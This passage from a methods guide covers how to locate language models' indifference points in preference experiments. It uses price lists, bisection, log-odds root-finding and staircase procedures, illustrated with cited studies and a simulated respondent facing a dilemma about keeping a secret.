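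Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used the same format with equal ratios. Their example compared a gamble, with a 30% chance of $200 and $100 otherwise, against seven sure amounts from $200 down to $100, each about 11% below the last. Two small models answered on behalf of 400 invented people. In simpler tasks, the models had treated women as more cautious than men, but here the researchers found no significant difference by sex or age. They suspect that the task was too complex for the models. The wide gaps between the sure amounts may also have contributed. The gamble's average payment, $130, lies between the listed amounts of $125.99 and $141.42, so a model that valued the gamble at $127 for one person and $140 for another would give the same seven answers for both.

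Cedro and colleagues spaced their 100 refunds much more closely, about 10% apart. Besides the hour's wait, they priced a 5-kilometre walk to a relocated appointment, an hour's delay to a food delivery, and an electric shock of half the intensity the user could tolerate.

| Model | Walk of 5 km | Food an hour late | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
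| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €2.84 | below €0.10 | above €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Mixtral has two censored results. The researchers also report an average price for each model. Mixtral's average of €252.72 is what you get by counting "above €1,000" as exactly €1,000, so it depends mostly on where the list ended.

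The long list also showed some models rejecting offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 even though they accepted smaller refunds. This was clearest for DeepSeek V3 with the wait and for Llama 3.3 with the late food. The cause is unknown, but the models may have reacted to the zero cents instead of the amount. The prompts stated every offer in euros and cents, and because the offers were spaced logarithmically, the powers of ten may have been almost the only ones with zero cents. With 100 rungs, a few odd rejections hardly move the fitted curve. But a list with rungs only at €0.10, €1, €10, €100 and €1,000 would include all three amounts, and a model that rejects them could appear never to accept. Moving the rungs to unremarkable amounts such as €11 or €112 avoids the problem.

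Most of the models also rejected or undervalued offers that had no downside for the user, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the models often called the offer suspicious. A wrong answer to an obvious question can therefore come from distrust or from misreading.

### Eleven rungs, fifty answers each

Mikaelson and colleagues used only eleven rungs, from 5 to 15 tokens, but asked 50 times at each. To compare gambles with different units, they rescaled each list so that its lowest rung was 0 and its highest was 1, then fitted a logistic curve. For the list from 5 to 15 tokens, 0.45 corresponds to 9.5 tokens.

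When a model switches abruptly from one choice to the other, no slope fits best. Suppose it takes the gamble 50 times out of 50 when the sure amount is 9 tokens, and the sure amount 50 times out of 50 when that amount is 10. A steeper curve then always fits better than a shallower one. To keep the slope finite, the researchers added a small penalty on large coefficients, called a ridge penalty. The data still do not determine where between 9 and 10 the curve crosses one half, and the fitted crossing ends up close to the middle.

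When Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B chose for themselves, each had an indifference point of 9.50 tokens. The gamble was an even chance of 20 tokens or none, so a model that maximises expected value gambles when the sure amount is 9 or less, takes the sure amount when it is 11 or more, and is indifferent at 10. These four models took the sure 10 tokens. Their answers therefore changed between 9 and 10, and the fit put the indifference point halfway, at 9.5. It would have been 10.5 if they had always gambled at 10, and 10 if they had chosen at random there.

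The missing half token therefore doesn't indicate a general dislike of risk. Mikaelson and colleagues describe 9.49 tokens as perfect risk neutrality, but elsewhere they call several models mildly risk-averse on bare gambles, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those two scored between 0.47 and 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. A model that takes the sure amount only at the tie would also score slightly below 0.5. To allow for this, the researchers count a model as risk-averse or risk-seeking only if its whole interval is more than half a rung from neutral.

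An experimenter can avoid the artefact by not placing a rung at the tie. If the gamble paid 21 tokens instead of 20, its expected value would be 10.5, so an expected-value maximiser would switch between 10 and 11, and the midpoint would be correct.

For their study of financial stakes, the researchers used a finer list. The gambles had expected values from $10 to $10 million, and each paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value. The list had 41 sure amounts running from the lower payoff to the higher, spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart. The researchers again asked each question 50 times, for 2,050 queries per gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Neighbouring rungs on the token list are 10% of the expected value apart, so GPT-5.6 Sol's whole change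 would have been smaller than the gap between two rungs and could have gone unnoticed.

### Forty-one rungs for the simulated respondent

A 41-rung list for the dilemma about the secret runs from x = 0 to x = 4 in steps of 0.1. Each rung has about 26% more people than the one below, so the numbers run 1, 1.3, 1.6, 2 and so on up to 10,000. In practice, the experimenter would round to whole people and skip duplicates at the bottom. With 50 answers at each rung, the respondent would on average reveal the secret about 2 times at 100 people, 6 times at 126, 13 at 158, 25 at 200, 37 at 251, 44 at 316 and 48 at 398. It would nearly always keep the secret at lower rungs and reveal it at higher ones.

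If the experimenter goes through the list only once, the answers look much less orderly. The respondent switches exactly once about half the time and at least three times otherwise, even though its choice curve rises steadily. Jack and colleagues mention an idea from research on people that fits this case well: apparently inconsistent choices may just mean that the person is indifferent over a range of rows. The experimenter should expect several switches close together whenever the gap between rungs is about as large as the spread of the curve.

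Suppose the respondent keeps the secret at every rung up to 158 people, reveals it at 200, keeps it at 251 and reveals it from 316 onwards. The first switch suggests an indifference point of 178 people, and the last suggests 282. Always using the first switch or always using the last gives a biased estimate. If the true indifference point is 200 people, the first switch averages about 165 over many passes and the last about 241.

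Counting avoids this bias. The experimenter counts the rungs at which the respondent kept the secret, K, and calculates

estimated θ = x₁ − d/2 + d × K,

where x₁ is the lowest rung and d the distance between rungs. In the example K is 24, so the estimate is 0 − 0.05 + 2.4 = 2.35, or 224 people. When there is only one switch, the formula gives the midpoint of the gap. It works as long as the answers at both ends of the list are nearly unanimous. Holt and Laury also relied on counting the choices of each option, as Jack and colleagues note. With repeated answers, a logistic fit does the same job and estimates the spread as well.

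Neither method is suitable if the curve really reverses, and only repeated answers can distinguish a real reversal from noise. Mikaelson and colleagues count a reversal when the rate of choosing the sure amount falls from one rung to the next by more than 5 percentage points and by more than 2.25 standard errors. With 50 answers per rung, that takes a fall of about 22 points when the rate is near one half, but a fall from 100% to 88% is enough. If the reversal is real, the experimenter should report every stake at which the curve crosses one half, or repeat the test with rungs close to the one that is out of line, to check whether the reversal occurs because that stake is a round number.

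Pooling answers from both option orders can also make a sharp flip look gradual. Suppose a model flips sharply at 150 people when one option comes first and at 270 when the other does. Between those stakes, its pooled answers are split evenly, so it appears undecided. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore accounted for option order when they measured how gradual each flip was.

### How far apart to put the rungs

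If a respondent flips sharply, a price list can only place the flip between two adjacent rungs, however many times the list is repeated. Suppose a model always keeps the secret when fewer than 210 people are at stake and always reveals it when more are. The table shows the results that lists of different lengths would give.

| Number of rungs from 1 to 10,000 | Ratio between neighbouring rungs | Gap containing the flip | Midpoint on the logarithmic scale |
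|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 to 1,000 | 316 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 100 to 251 | 158 |
| 21 | 1.6 | 158 to 251 | 200 |
| 41 | 1.26 | 200 to 251 | 224 |
| 81 | 1.12 | 200 to 224 | 211 |

The 21-rung list happens to come closer to 210 than the 41-rung list does, but an experimenter who doesn't know the answer can't count on that. Either list shows only that the choice changes somewhere in the gap between two rungs, so that gap is the result to report.

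Repetition does help with the simulated respondent, whose flip is gradual. One pass through the 41 rungs gives an estimate that is typically off by a factor of about 1.26. Fifty passes, which take 2,050 queries, reduce the typical error to about 3%. For such a respondent, the error depends little on how the experimenter divides a fixed number of queries between rungs and repetitions. Eleven rungs with 50 answers each (550 queries) and 41 rungs with 13 answers each (533 queries) both give a typical error of about 7%.

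An experimenter who doesn't know whether a model's choice will flip sharply or gradually should use more rungs and fewer repeats, because extra rungs are better for a sharp flip and the balance doesn't matter for a gradual one. Thirteen answers are still enough to detect a large reversal. Using more rungs and fewer repeats helps most with the many current models that flip between neighbouring rungs, because after a few unanimous answers at a rung, further repeats add almost no information.

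Even so, most of the queries are wasted. The simulated respondent's less likely answer has a probability above 5% at only five of the 41 rungs, those from 126 to 316 people. The other 36 rungs use 1,800 of the full list's 2,050 queries.

### Asking the model to name its price

It takes only one question to ask the model directly how many people would have to be at risk before it revealed the secret, while the list takes many. But stating a threshold and making a choice are different tasks, and the answers often disagree.

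A 2026 experiment tested whether models' choices between gambles agree with the prices they put on them. It used 28 pairs of gambles and four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5). One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a poor chance of a large one. In separate calls, each model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. The choice and the prices favoured different gambles 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these cases, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the same reversal in people in 1971.

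A model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so the experimenter calculated the smallest disagreement that the answers allow. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of its choices must conflict with its prices, however one pairs them. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest, so chance explains only a small part of the conflict. One possible reason for the conflict is that a question about dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the odds of winning.

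Holt and Laury designed their list to include only choices because buying and selling prices can imply very different attitudes to risk in the same person.

The 2026 experiment is indirect evidence about indifference points, because it compared prices with choices between two gambles, not with the point where the choice flips on a price list. Two experiments with people (340 students and 1,215 online workers) made the comparison more directly, and those who answered a price list valued seeing a film less than those who named a price. One would have to measure for each dilemma whether language models differ in the same direction, and by how much.

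Asking the model at what stakes its choice would change is still useful for planning the list. An experimenter can ask a few times and space the stakes most closely around the answers, while keeping the end points far enough apart to catch a change elsewhere. If the model's answer is 50 people but its choices change at 200, the exchange rate should come from the choices, because they are what a user would encounter when the model has to decide.

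## Bisecting the range

Most questions on a price list concern stakes where the answer is almost certain, and bisection skips them. After each answer, the experimenter discards the half of the range that the answer rules out and asks the next question at the midpoint of the remaining half.

### The procedure and its cost

1. Start with a low and a high stake at which the model makes opposite choices. The end-point test has already found them.
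2. Ask at the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, this is the square root of the two stakes multiplied together, so the midpoint of 1 and 10,000 people is 100.
3. If the model picks the first option, the flip must be higher, and the midpoint becomes the new low end. If it picks the second, the midpoint becomes the new high end.
4. Repeat until the remaining interval, or bracket, is narrow enough. Report the bracket and its midpoint.

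Each answer halves the bracket, so the number of questions is

log₂(range / wanted precision), rounded up.

The dilemma about the secret has a range of 4 on the logarithmic scale. Bisecting it to a precision of 0.05, which is a factor of about 1.12 in the number of people, takes seven questions, because log₂(4/0.05) = log₂(80) ≈ 6.3. A price list with the same precision has 81 rungs. Raising the top of the range from 10,000 to 100,000 people would add 20 rungs to the list but no questions to the bisection, because log₂(100) is still below 7, so an experimenter who bisects can start with a wide range.

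Bisection works well on a model that changes its choice at a sharp threshold. If the model always keeps the secret below 210 people and always reveals it above that number, seven questions narrow the threshold to between 205 and 221 people.

### What one wrong answer does

The simulated respondent has an indifference point of about 200 people, and the probability that it picks each option changes gradually with the number of people. The table shows its answers to seven questions when every answer correctly indicates whether the indifference point is higher or lower.

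| Question | People harmed | x | Chance of revealing | Answer | Remaining bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 5% | keep | 100 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 99.9% | reveal | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 316 | 2.50 | 88% | reveal | 100 to 316 |
| 4 | 178 | 2.25 | 38% | keep | 178 to 316 |
| 5 | 237 | 2.375 | 68% | reveal | 178 to 237 |
| 6 | 205 | 2.3125 | 53% | reveal | 178 to 205 |
| 7 | 191 | 2.281 | 45% | keep | 191 to 205 |

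The estimate is 198 people, but the chance of getting all seven answers right is 10%. In the other 90% of runs, the final bracket does not contain the indifference point.

Suppose the respondent keeps the secret at 316 people, which happens 12% of the time. The bracket becomes 316 to 1,000, which no longer contains the true value of 200. The respondent will most likely reveal the secret at each of the remaining questions, at 562, 422, 365 and 340 people, and the search then ends with an estimate of 328. No later answer can bring the search back below 316, so asking more questions does not help. After 20 questions the bracket would be a few millionths wide on the logarithmic scale but no closer to 200.

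In *Comparison of Bisection-Based and Adaptive Psychophysical Methods for Eliciting Indifference Points*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, Chang (2025) names this as one of two weaknesses that users of bisection have overlooked. The other is that the search can never reach the indifference point if the starting range does not contain it.

Wrong answers are common near the indifference point but add little error, because the bracket is already close to it. Early wrong answers add much more. For the simulated respondent, one of the first three answers is wrong in 16% of runs, and those runs account for 63% of the mean squared error. Over all runs, the estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.37, and about one run in five is off by a factor of more than 1.5. One pass through the 41-rung price list is typically off by a factor of 1.26, so bisection is somewhat less accurate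 but needs about a sixth as many questions.

### Majority votes

The obvious repair is to ask each question several times and follow the majority. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives a bound for this. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, the majority of R answers is wrong with a probability of at most

exp(−2(½ − ρ)²R).

The number of repeats therefore grows with the inverse square of the distance between ρ and one half. The bound is conservative. For a 1% error at 316 people, it gives 16 repeats, but an exact calculation shows that seven are enough. By the same calculation, one answer is enough at 1,000 people and three at 100, but the experimenter needs about 40 at 237, almost 90 at 178 and about 1,400 at 205.

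Those 1,400 answers aren't worth collecting, because an error at 205 people moves the estimate very little. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) defines the problem with this in mind. The search only has to end at a stake where the probability is close to the target, so a question needs enough repeats to be reliable only when the probability is further away than that. Bisection with repeats is still somewhat wasteful, because all the steps have to succeed and a longer search therefore needs more repeats at every step. Algorithms published in 2007 avoid this increase. Probabilistic bisection, covered later, doesn't discard half the range after any single answer.

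With five answers at each step, a search takes 35 questions, and the typical error for the simulated respondent falls from 37% to about 17%. The chance of going wrong at 316 people drops from 12% to 1.4%.

Varying the number of repeats uses the questions more efficiently. The experimenter keeps asking at the same stake until one answer has come up three more times than the other. At 316 people, this takes about four questions on average and gives the wrong result 0.2% of the time. At 205 people, it takes about nine and is wrong 41% of the time, but a wrong result there has little effect on the final estimate.

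A majority vote helps only if repeated answers can differ. At a temperature of zero they hardly ever do, so five repeats are no better than one. The experimenter then has to vary something that shouldn't affect the choice, such as the order of the options or the wording.

### Going back and starting again

A safeguard that takes fewer questions is to ask again at one end of the bracket when that end looks doubtful. In the wrong run above, every answer after the mistake was "reveal", and the low end stayed at 316. A long run of identical answers suggests an earlier mistake, although it also occurs when the indifference point really is just above 316. The experimenter can check by asking again at 316, where the simulated respondent would reveal the secret in 88% of single repeats, and the majority of five repeats would be "reveal" nearly 99% of the time. If the new result contradicts the old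 answer, the experimenter restores the previous low end, 100 people, and continues.

Modified binary search (MOBS) does this automatically. Richard Tyrrell and D. Alfred Owens introduced it in 1988 to measure the resting state of the eyes. The program stores the last three values of each end of the range. After two identical answers in a row, it repeats the question at the end that has not moved, and if the new answer contradicts the old one, it returns that end to its previous value. In the example, the check would come after the answers at 562 and 422 people. Chang notes a criticism that these rules lack a theoretical justification.

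Re-testing only the final bracket a few times cannot confirm or refute it when the bracket is narrower than the spread, because answers at both ends are then close to evenly split. Some experiments on people end with a slider that covers three times the width of the final bracket. This can correct a late mistake, but not an early one. In the wrong run, the slider's range would start at 294 people, so it would not include 200.

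The experimenter can also repeat the search from shifted end points. Starting from 2 and 12,000 people, the first questions are at 155, 1,363 and 460 instead of 100, 1,000 and 316. An unlucky answer in one run then probably won't recur at the same place in the next, and any bias due to the position of the midpoints tends to average out. If the model flips sharply, the two final brackets overlap. For the simulated respondent, the two estimates typically differ by a factor of about 1.5, a sign that the flip is gradual and that a single run is not enough.

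Five such runs take 35 questions, as many as one search with five votes per step. Averaging their results on the logarithmic scale gives a typical error of roughly 15%, slightly lower than with the majority vote. A majority vote discards the margin, which is informative near the indifference point.

### Bisection against staircases

Chang compared bisection with several alternatives on a simulated person who chose between gambles. The person weighed losses more heavily than gains and followed a logistic choice rule at one of three levels of consistency. Offered an even chance of winning or losing 2,000, the most consistent version made the wrong choice less than once in 10¹⁵ trials, the moderate version once in 100 million, and the least consistent more than once in ten. Each simulated experiment measured 12 amounts in sequence, using each one in the question for the next. Chang ran every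 combination 1,000 times.

The alternatives included MOBS and two kinds of staircase, PEST and accelerated stochastic approximation (ASA). In PEST, the step shrinks when the answer changes and grows during a long run of identical answers. In ASA, the step shrinks a little with each change of direction. When every method ran until its steps were smaller than 5, the average number of questions per amount was as follows:

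| Method | Most consistent | Moderate | Least consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection, starting range of 5,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| MOBS | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| PEST | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| ASA | 117 | 138 | 144 |

All the methods did well with the most consistent person. With the other two, ASA had the smallest errors, followed by PEST, MOBS and then bisection. The table's question counts for ASA are higher than necessary, because its estimate had often settled long before its steps became small enough to stop. Under a looser stopping rule, ASA needed about 11, 17 and 19 questions for the three people, with similar accuracy.

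Chang then limited every method to five or ten questions. With five, most methods gave biased results. With ten, bisection had the smallest errors for the most consistent person. ASA did best for the least consistent, though no method was precise there. For the moderate person, the best methods were ASA and a hybrid that used bisection until the steps were below 500 and then switched to ASA. The simulated respondent in the dilemma about the secret has a spread of 2.5% of the range, which is closest to this moderate case.

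The starting range mattered as much as the method. One common rule sets the first midpoint where the two gambles have the same average payoff and derives the range from it. This range was sometimes too narrow to contain the true value, and the estimates were biased at every level of consistency. Fixing the width at 5,000 removed the bias for all but the least consistent person.

Chang also counted how often the 12 amounts came out in an impossible order. For the least consistent person, with ten questions per amount, this happened in about 90% of runs of a simplified bisection that halves the step each time but keeps no bracket. It did not happen with ordinary bisection, because the brackets prevent it. Orderly results from bisection are therefore weak evidence that the answers were reliable.

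Early mistakes affect the result more in these simulations than they would in a single dilemma, because each error carries over into later questions. The simulations also assume that errors are random and independent, but a language model's errors can depend on particular numbers or wordings.

### A binary search on Qwen3

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, bisected a language model's choices about waiting for money. They took a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. For each question they kept the immediate reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward by binary search, in up to 20 steps and up to 20 times the immediate reward. From the amount at the flip they calculated a discount rate per day:

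k = (later reward / immediate reward − 1) / delay in days.

A larger k means less patience. At a k of 0.018, $100 in 30 days is worth about $65 today, and at 0.0025 it is worth about $93.

The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both small and open-weight. Each played an adult with a stable job or a heroin user in treatment, and answered either in a single word or after brief reasoning. When a model never changed its choice, the researchers recorded "no boundary found".

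| Model and persona | Answer | Flips found, out of 27 | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, stable job | one word | 26 | 0.018 |
| 4B, heroin user | one word | 24 | 0.033 |
| 4B, stable job | after reasoning | 10 | 0.037 |
| 4B, heroin user | after reasoning | 3 | 0.117 |
| 8B, stable job | one word | 8 | 0.057 |
| 8B, heroin user | one word | 9 | 0.002 |
| 8B, stable job | after reasoning | 12 | 0.046 |
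| 8B, heroin user | after reasoning | 13 | 0.012 |

The searches found a flip in 105 of 216 cases. The medians leave out the other 111, so it is risky to compare medians between rows. The 0.117 is based on three questions. The missing cases include some of the strongest preferences. With reasoning, the 4B model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and it cited inflation when it refused a smaller sum. The searches were also capped at 20 times the immediate reward, so the highest k they could measure depends on the delay. If a model never flips, the search shows that its k is above 2.7 when the delay is 7 days, but only that it is above 0.12 when the delay is 160 days.

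A search can also fail to find a flip because the model is too patient. When playing the heroin user, the 8B model preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, so there was no flip to find in the range. A report of "no boundary found" should therefore state which option the model kept choosing.

In their study's main text, Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models as several times more patient than people. They base this on the ordinary questionnaire, which gave a k of 0.0025 for the 4B model and 0.013 for human controls. The binary search gave a k of 0.018 for the same model, which is less patient than the controls. They take the disagreement as a sign that the models lack a stable preference.

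Their search log includes a switch located to the nearest dollar. The 4B model, answering as the heroin user, preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait for $925. Its written reasoning was almost the same both times and argued for taking the money today. The researchers always used the model's most probable token, so repeating a question gives the same answer, but that does not make the indifference point accurate to a dollar. If the answers switch back and forth between, say, $800 and $940, bisection finds one of the switches and misses the others. A few questions at nearby amounts would have shown whether the model consistently chose to wait above $925.

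### Midpoints that are round numbers

Bisection on a logarithmic scale tends to land on powers of ten. If the range is 1 to 10,000 people, the first question is at 100 and the second is at 10 or 1,000. Cedro and colleagues used a range of €0.10 to €1,000. Its first midpoint is €10, one of the powers of ten that some of their models rejected, and the next is €1 or €100.

A single odd answer at the first midpoint determines which half of the range the search keeps. DeepSeek V3's fitted price for an hour's wait was €1.82. If it rejected €10 and €100 in a bisection but answered normally at other amounts, the search would end just above €100, more than 50 times the fitted price. The end-point test could also fail, because the top of the range, €1,000, is another power of ten.

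Uneven end points solve the problem of round midpoints. For a range of €0.07 to €900, the first question is at €7.94 and the second is at €0.75 or €84.52, depending on the answer. It takes a minute to list the first few midpoints before starting and move the ends if any midpoint is round.

### Reading the log-odds instead of the answers

A yes-or-no answer shows which side of the indifference point a stake is on, but not how far away it is. The simulated respondent keeps the secret at 10 people and nearly always at 100, and the two answers look the same. The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of revealing to the probability of keeping, are −13 at 10 people, −3 at 100 and zero at the indifference point.

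If the experimenter can see the token probabilities, one query gives the log-odds directly, without the wrong answers that random sampling can cause. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses log-odds for moral judgements because they remain informative when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In 59% of its examples, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1. It adds the probabilities of several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", before taking the logarithm.

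Finding the indifference point then becomes a matter of finding where a curve crosses zero, for which numerical analysis has fast methods. A simple one works like this:

1. Read the log-odds at both ends of the range.
2. Draw a straight line between the two readings and ask at the stake where the line crosses zero.
3. Replace the end whose log-odds have the same sign as the new reading, and repeat until the reading is close to zero.

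For the simulated respondent, the log-odds are −23 at 1 person and +17 at 10,000. The line through these two readings crosses zero at x = 2.3, which is exactly the indifference point because this respondent's log-odds rise in a straight line. A real model's log-odds may instead follow a curve. If they levelled off near −6 and +6 far from the indifference point, the next questions would be at about 101, 428 and 201 people, and five readings would be enough. If the curve bends so sharply that the estimates improve slowly, the program can use an ordinary bisection step instead.

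Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read log-odds from seven open-weight models choosing between investments with different returns and risks. Each question took one pass through the model. As an investment changed gradually from worse to better than a fixed alternative, the log-odds passed through zero in every model. This is a mild test because it covered only cases where the model had ranked the two extremes on opposite sides of the alternative, and it did not check for extra crossings.

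They also measured how strongly the models favoured a letter. When options A and B were identical, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 31B put nearly all the probability on one letter. The paper treats this as economically harmless because either letter leads to the same investment. It matters a great deal for a search, though, because the search ends where the options are almost equally attractive. If the letter A adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option carries it, the simulated respondent's crossing moves from 200 people to about 400 in one order and 100 in the other.

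Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by asking every question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two A-minus-B readings, which cancels the letter's advantage and leaves the preference. This takes two queries per stake. They also found that adding a third, clearly worse option often changed the log-odds between the original two, so readings with and without a "neither" option are not interchangeable.

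The first token of a reply can differ from the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token could be mistaken for a choice of A. Buchanan and Foster reduced this risk by starting the model's reply with "I choose Option", but Llama 3.1 70B still put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two letters. The experimenter should check this share before trusting the log-odds, and compare a few of the log-odds readings with complete answers.

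The main obstacle is access to the model's token probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI provided the log probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but nothing comparable was available for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models in that study. In 2026, Buchanan and Foster still had to estimate most closed models' preferences from repeated answers. Even when the probabilities are visible, if a model reasons before answering, its log-odds reflect its choice after only one line of reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample several to find the indifference point.

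## Raising stakes step by step and running a staircase

A simple method, one-way titration, starts with a small stake and raises it until the model changes its choice. If the model's answers vary from one call to the next, this method underestimates the indifference point. A staircase avoids most of that error because it continues after the first change, lowering the stake and raising it again to keep the questions close to the indifference point.

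### Stopping at the first flip

In the dilemma about the secret, the experimenter starts with one person at stake and raises the number by a fixed ratio until the model reveals the secret. The estimate is the midpoint of the last two stakes. Psychophysicists call this titration the method of limits. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, a standard account of staircases in hearing research, criticized the method because most of the questions are far from the threshold and the estimate can depend heavily on the step size and the starting level.

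The error arises because every question below the indifference point is another chance to stop too early. The simulated respondent, whose indifference point is 200 people, reveals the secret only 5% of the time at 100 people. But with steps of 0.02 on the logarithmic scale (about 5% more people each time), the experimenter has also asked at 95, 91, 87 and so on. Together these questions give a 24% chance that the titration has stopped by the time it reaches 100. The chance of getting past a stake xₙ without a flip is the product

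(1 − P(x₁)) × (1 − P(x₂)) × … × (1 − P(xₙ)),

and finer steps add more factors to it. With steps of 0.02, the product falls below one half at x = 2.1, so the median first flip is at 126 people.

The next table gives the average result for several step sizes, calculated on the logarithmic scale.

| Step in x | Increase in people per step | Average number of questions | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
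| 0.4 | 151% | 7 | 192 people |
| 0.2 | 58% | 13 | 184 people |
| 0.1 | 26% | 24 | 165 people |
| 0.05 | 12% | 45 | 145 people |
| 0.02 | 5% | 105 | 119 people |

Finer steps therefore cost more and make the average estimate worse. (The last average is below the median flip of 126 because the estimate is a midpoint and because some runs stop very early.)

This problem doesn't arise when a model flips sharply. If its threshold is 210 people, the titration stops at the first rung above 210, so finer steps locate the flip more precisely. But bisection reaches similar precision in about eight questions, while a titration with steps of 0.02 needs more than a hundred.

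The usual remedy is to run a second series downwards from 10,000 people and average the two results. The falling series also stops too early, so its estimate is too high. With steps of 0.02, it averages 334 people, and the midpoint between that and the rising series' 119 on the logarithmic scale is 200. With steps of 0.1, the two series take about 42 questions and are typically off by a factor of 1.27. One pass through the 41-rung price list is equally accurate and takes about as many questions.

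The two errors cancel only if both series use the same steps and the choice curve is symmetric. Suppose a model starts to reveal the secret some of the time at 20 people and almost always reveals it above 250. The rising series then stops much too low and the falling one only slightly too high, so their average is still too low.

### Continuing past the flip

A staircase raises the stake each time after the model picks the first option and lowers it each time after the model picks the second. In the example, the number of people goes up when the model keeps the secret and down when the model reveals it.

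To see where this leads, let the step be d and the probability of revealing be P. The stake rises by d with probability 1 − P and falls by d with probability P, so the average change is

d(1 − P) − dP = d(1 − 2P).

This is positive when P is below one half and negative when P is above it. The stake therefore drifts towards the indifference point, where P is exactly one half. It never settles there, because each answer moves it again. With steps of 0.1, five out of six questions put to the simulated respondent are, in the long run, at 158, 200 or 251 people.

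The derivation doesn't depend on the logistic formula. According to Levitt, the only essential assumption is that the curve rises steadily over the range the experimenter tests.

A staircase can also recover from an early mistake that would ruin a bisection. If the respondent mistakenly keeps the secret at 316 people, the stake rises by only one step, and the next answers will probably bring it back down.

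The run below starts at 13 people with steps of 0.4. The step halves after the first reversal and again after the second, then stays at 0.1. The answers are invented but plausible for the simulated respondent.

| Question | People harmed | x | Answer | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.1 | keep | |
| 2 | 32 | 1.5 | keep | |
| 3 | 79 | 1.9 | keep | |
| 4 | 200 | 2.3 | keep | |
| 5 | 501 | 2.7 | reveal | 1st, step becomes 0.2 |
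| 6 | 316 | 2.5 | reveal | |
| 7 | 200 | 2.3 | keep | 2nd, step becomes 0.1 |
| 8 | 251 | 2.4 | reveal | 3rd |
| 9 | 200 | 2.3 | reveal | |
| 10 | 158 | 2.2 | keep | 4th |
| 11 | 200 | 2.3 | keep | |
| 12 | 251 | 2.4 | keep | |
| 13 | 316 | 2.5 | reveal | 5th |
| 14 | 251 | 2.4 | reveal | |
| 15 | 200 | 2.3 | reveal | |
| 16 | 158 | 2.2 | reveal | |
| 17 | 126 | 2.1 | keep | 6th |
| 18 | 158 | 2.2 | keep | |
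| 19 | 200 | 2.3 | reveal | 7th |
| 20 | 158 | 2.2 | keep | 8th, stop |

The last six reversals are at 2.4, 2.2, 2.5, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.2. Their average is 2.28, which corresponds to 192 people. A logistic curve fitted to all 20 answers crosses one half at about 201 people and has a spread of 0.08. The true values are 200 and 0.1. For 20 questions at these stakes, the standard error of the fitted indifference point is a factor of about 1.14. The seven-question bisection was typically off by a factor of 1.37.

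### Choosing the settings

Levitt advises starting with a large step when the experimenter knows little about the curve, and making it smaller as the run continues. A first step of a tenth of the range, as in the example, crosses the whole range in ten questions. A small first step wastes many questions if the starting point is a poor guess.

**When to reduce the step.** Halving the step at the first reversal saves questions, but that reversal may come from a mistaken answer, leaving the staircase to take small steps far from the indifference point. In *Effect of an auditory static distractor*, Kemp, Tarlao and colleagues (2026) asked participants which way a sound was circling them and adjusted its speed based on their answers. They halved the step only after the third and fifth reversals.

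Levitt also describes a rule that sets the step on the nth question to c/n, where c is a constant. The best c is half the inverse of the curve's slope at the indifference point, which is 2s for a logistic curve. For the simulated respondent, the steps would be 0.2, 0.1, 0.067 and so on. They would add up to only about 0.7 after 20 questions, so a staircase that started at 13 people would still be well below 200. ASA, one of the methods in Chang's comparison, is an accelerated version of this rule.

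A final step of 0.05 to 0.1 is reasonable for the simulated respondent. In the simulations in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method* (Kaernbach, 1991), errors were smallest with a step slightly less than half the spread s. Larger steps did better in short runs, and steps that were too large did less harm than steps that were too small. These simulations were of a hearing task and aimed at 75% correct answers, so they are only a rough guide for dilemmas.

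Levitt recommends continuing a staircase for at least six or eight reversals. Kemp and colleagues stopped each staircase after 12 reversals or 60 questions, whichever came first. The limit on questions is necessary because a model that never changes its choice produces no reversals.

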